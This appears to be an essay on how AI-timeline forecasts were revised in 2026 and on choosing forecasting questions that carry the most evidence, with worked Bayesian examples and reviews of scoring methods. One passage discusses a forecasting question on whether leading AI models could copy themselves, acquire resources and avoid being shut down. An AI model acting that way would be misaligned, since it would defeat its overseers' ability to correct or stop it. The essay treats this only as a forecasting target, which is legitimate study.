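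After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. If horizons grow exponentially, that removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂3). At 4 to 5.5 months per doubling, this accounts for about 6 to 9 of the roughly 18 months by which his median moved. Between a third and a half of the revision therefore came from a judgement about the required horizon, which no resolved forecast had tested. Most of the rest came from measurements of actual models, including the 12-hour estimate with its very wide interval.

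In August, AI Futures Project added two ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The dates moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and an automated coder's at 20, and estimated that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives about May 2028.

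That result depends heavily on the starting value. The same method gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, and September 2027 with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. The group found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs.

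The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

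Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under their own model, which was less than three months old, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Unlike the earlier revisions, this one followed from a failed forecast.

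The failure is only as certain as METR's estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Suppose a researcher gives equal weight to the group's model, which put 4% on a speed-up of at least 1.7, and a rival view that put 30% on it. If a speed-up that large had certainly happened, the weight on the rival view would rise to 88%. If it certainly had not, the weight would fall to 42%. A researcher who has read METR's assessment and thinks there is an even chance that the speed-up is that large should put 65% on the rival view, halfway between the two.

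Lifland and colleagues then estimated new dates partly by keeping only the simulated futures in their model that matched METR's estimate. This is a legitimate way to update, but it relies on fewer than 4% of the simulations, and an outcome that far into the tail is also a sign that the model is wrong. The group looked for why the model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved their median later.

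Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it, the 2027 forecast will never resolve.

### Benchmark pace, revenue, real-world effects and arrival dates

The results justify different updates on these four subjects, and the 2025 benchmark forecasts justify almost none. The median forecasts were too high on one test, too low on two and almost exact on the other two, and the outcomes fell within the forecast intervals. The longer trend is a stronger reason to update. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows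 only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Someone who still assumes that time horizons double every seven months, the rate up to mid-2024, should therefore move to about four months. That raises expected growth over a year from about 3.3-fold to 8-fold. But the evidence for the faster rate comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November results were much weaker on more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful.

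Revenue forecasts deserve a larger correction than benchmark forecasts. The survey was too low by nearly half, and *AI 2027* was slightly too low on OpenAI. Cotra, who had forecast $17 billion for 2025, gave a median of $110 billion for December 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the actual 2025 figure. Wiblin (2026) said in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion by the end of the year, about the 69th percentile of her forecast. Her wide interval was therefore a good response to the earlier miss. But these forecasts all concern the same few companies, so they amount to one or two surprises.

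Forecasters erred in both directions on real-world effects, expecting too little spending on AI and too much public concern about it. The evidence on how useful AI is at work is also inconsistent. A METR trial of early-2025 tools found that experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, a later study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 times. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap must come from differences in method, since messy company projects are unlike METR's tasks. But the gap is a good reason not to treat an accurate benchmark forecast as evidence about AI's effect on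 ordinary work.

The resolved forecasts provide very little evidence about arrival dates. The survey couldn't distinguish people who expected human-level AI before 2030 from people who expected it later, and grading *AI 2027* gives dates almost a year apart depending on the averaging method. METR's November estimate is stronger evidence that automated research is near, but most of its support is secret, and it describes one company. A researcher who fully accepts the estimate should move a long way toward 2027, while one who gives it even odds of being right should move perhaps half as far.

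Forecasts of extreme milestones that will resolve soon won't help much either. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, the odds favoring a rival who had said 2% over her should rise by a factor of 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09.

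## Which forecasts teach the most when few will resolve?

Researchers can't make more forecasts resolve, but they can choose questions whose results are likely to provide more evidence.

To compare questions, a researcher can calculate how many bits each will provide on average if one of two rival views is right. Suppose the right view gives an event the probability a and its rival gives it b. If the event happens, the right view gains log₂(a/b) bits. If it doesn't, the right view gains log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) bits, which is a loss when a is larger than b. Weighting the two results by how often they occur gives:

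expected evidence = a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

When few forecasts will resolve, the most useful questions are those that provide the most expected evidence about which view is right. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano gave 8%. If 16% was right, a gold would provide 1 bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view and no gold would provide 0.131 bits against it, so the expected evidence was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131, or about 0.05 bits. A question on which two views say 70% and 30% provides 0.49 bits on average if either view is right, about ten times as much. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, or about 9 independent questions of the second kind and about 90 of the first.

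| Right view | Rival view | Expected evidence | Independent questions to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.006 bits | 766 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.03 bits | 139 |
| 16% | 8% | 0.05 bits | 87 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.49 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.54 bits | 2 |

If an event has a 2% chance under one view and a 1% chance under the other, its happening would double the odds between the two views, just as the Olympiad gold did. But it would happen so rarely that the question provides, on average, only about a ninth as much evidence as the Olympiad question.

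The last column gives averages, so with bad luck a researcher may need more questions. Suppose one view gives each of nine events a 70% chance and the other gives each a 30% chance. At least seven events must happen for the evidence to favor the 70% view by 20 to 1, and the chance of that is 46% if the 70% view is right. With twenty questions, at least twelve events must happen, and the chance is 89%.

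### Forecast the quantity

Suppose two forecasts of next year's best score on a test are bell curves centered on 60% and 70%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one of them is right, the actual score will provide 0.72 bits of evidence for it on average. Asking only whether the score will pass 65%, halfway between the forecasts, would provide 0.45 bits. At those rates, it would take about six scores or ten yes-or-no answers to reach evidence of 20 to 1.

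A badly placed threshold wastes even more information. Asking whether the score will pass 90% provides 0.06 bits if the higher forecast is right, because the answer is probably no under both forecasts. On a forecasting site that accepts only yes-or-no questions, a researcher can recover 0.57 bits by asking about two thresholds, 60% and 70%.

Exact scores can also mislead more than thresholds, because the evidence they provide depends on the shape of the whole curve. Under the bell curves, a best score of 100% would favour the higher forecast by 33 to 1, while passing the 65% threshold would favour it by only 2.2 to 1. If both forecasters were overconfident and their curves should have been 1.9 times as wide, the score of 100% would favour the higher forecast by only 2.6 to 1. It is therefore safer to correct the widths before counting the evidence.

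### Say in advance what each answer would change

Two people can disagree sharply about a question that has little to do with their main dispute. They can check for this before the question resolves by writing down how each possible answer would change their views on that dispute.

Conservation of expected evidence requires a person's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold if a milestone did or didn't happen, weighted by the chance of each outcome. If a milestone with a 30% chance would raise someone's probability of powerful AI by 2035 from 40% to 60%, its absence must lower that probability to about 31%. Writing these numbers down in advance makes it harder to decide after a miss that the milestone never mattered.

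Conditional forecasts prevent a different mistake, counting one cause several times. Recall the sceptic and the optimist who disagreed about five AI milestones only because they gave a much stronger model 20% and 60% chances of coming out. If the optimist is right, the first milestone provides 0.32 bits of evidence on average, so five independent ones would provide 1.6 bits. But milestones that depend on the model in this way can't provide more than 0.55 bits on average, however many there are, and a single question about whether the model came out would provide that much.

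### Compare forecasters on the same questions

Scoring a forecaster against a baseline or a rival on the same questions accounts for how hard the questions are and removes much of the luck from the comparison.

The comparison should use the size of the gap between scores, though, because rewarding only the winner can lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, describe a contestant who knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she reports those probabilities, she beats her rivals only when the likelier outcome occurs more than 70% of the time. If she says 70% and 30% instead, she wins whenever it occurs more than 60% of the time. She therefore has a reason to report the wrong numbers, even when there are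 many events.

Revised forecasts also provide some evidence before the question resolves. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) describes two forecasters who bet against each other at each revision. Each stakes the amount that would make their money grow fastest if their own forecast were right. Each forecaster's share of the money then matches the weight that Bayes' theorem would give them. In the paper's example, the two forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter.

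| Forecaster | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Average Brier score | Final share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.145 | 41% |
| Alice | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.145 | 59% |

The home team won, and Alice and Bob have the same Brier score. Alice did better in the betting because Bob twice moved to a probability she already held. In Beuoy's simulated games, betting identified the correct model 96% of the time when the rival model overreacted to recent points, compared with 80% for average Brier scores. Betting did worse in some other single games, but after five games it was the most accurate method in 98 of 110 scenarios.

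Credit earned before resolution is provisional, because later forecasts can be worse than earlier ones. The betting market on the 2025 Olympiad stood at 82% in May and 45% shortly before the contest. Someone who forecast 82% before everyone else would have gained credit in May and lost much of it by July.

### Score forecasts against better forecasters

When an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a poor Brier score of 0.88, even though the forecast was close to the true probability. In *WOMAC* ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to remove this kind of luck by scoring people against other forecasters instead of the outcome. To score one person on one question, the method ranks everyone else by their accuracy on the other questions, then averages the forecasts that roughly the top 5% made on this question. If that average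 is 4%, the forecaster who said 6% gets a penalty of 0.0004.

The earlier example needed 336 questions to reliably tell a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60%. Comparing their forecasts with the peer average cuts this to 16 if the average is typically within 10 points of the true probability and its errors are unbiased and unrelated from question to question.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest, and on 304 people and 58 questions from an IARPA tournament. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone on them with both WOMAC and ordinary scoring, and compared the results with ordinary scores on ten other questions. WOMAC predicted those scores better in both datasets. Its advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, and was smaller in the IARPA data. Changing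 the size of the top group or using 100 forecasters instead of all 1,683 hardly mattered.

Both sets of questions came from the same contest each time, so an event that affected many questions could help the same people on both sets. The experiment doesn't show how well WOMAC scores predict accuracy in a later year.

The theory behind WOMAC assumes that questions are independent and that forecasters' errors on a question are unrelated once the true probability is fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest handling related questions by fitting each cluster separately. Shared errors are harder to fix. If the true probability is 70% and the best peers all say 60%, a forecaster who also says 60% gets a perfect score, while one who correctly says 70% gets a penalty. More questions with the same error would make the wrong ranking look more certain. Choosing peers by their results gives some protection,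 but not much when few questions have resolved. WOMAC is therefore better suited to subjects where the best forecasters' errors vary than to AI progress, which most participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated.

### A search for questions that would settle a dispute

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to find the short-run questions that would most change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most of them worked on AI safety or studied AI as generalist researchers.

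Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and in video calls. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 question ideas, most of which would resolve by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

The debate hardly narrowed the gap. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

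One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. If 25% is right, the question provides 0.86 bits of evidence about whose forecast was better, more than most rows of the table above. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement about the chance of catastrophe by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to just 1%. The median concerned participant's forecast would be 25% after a yes and 23% after a no. The question tests forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but the two groups mostly disagree about what would happen after that.

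Questions that would narrow a disagreement on average are hard to find because of conservation of expected evidence. If both sides give a yes the same probability, the average gap between their forecasts after the answer must equal the gap before it. For example, the median participant in each group gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to AI alignment that most people who had studied it carefully accepted. A yes would cut the concerned group's median forecast on the disputed question to 2% and almost close the gap. But a no is 19 times as likely and would raise that median slightly, which cancels the expected gain. A question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about both how likely the answer is and what it would mean.

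Six questions would not have changed the median estimate of catastrophe in either group, so their results would not help settle this dispute. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

The most informative 2030 question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The answers would usefully summarise the evidence that arrives by then, but a researcher couldn't use them to decide which developments to watch.

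Part of the difficulty is that 2030 is too early. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years. For the concerned group, the most informative question overall was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, but few researchers can wait that long for an answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend a portfolio that balances questions that can be scored soon with questions that matter more for policy.

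Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would update if several questions resolved the same way, so nobody knows how much of the gap the whole set would close. Ten questions as good as the best one, each closing 5% of the remaining gap, would together close about 40% of the original gap. But if one cause decided all ten, they might close little more than 5%.

Asking experts what would change their minds may produce more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of extinction risk. Some of these events were conditional on an earlier one. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts on the 75 resulting questions. In a comparison using a subset of the 75, the average question resolving in 2030 was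 nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative question from the interviews, about large-scale deaths caused by AI by 2050, provided only 6% of the information that knowing the final outcome would.

All of these figures depend on how people say they will update, and nobody has yet checked whether they do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up when the questions resolve in 2030. Some evidence comes from researchers who have tested their disagreements with a rival. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.
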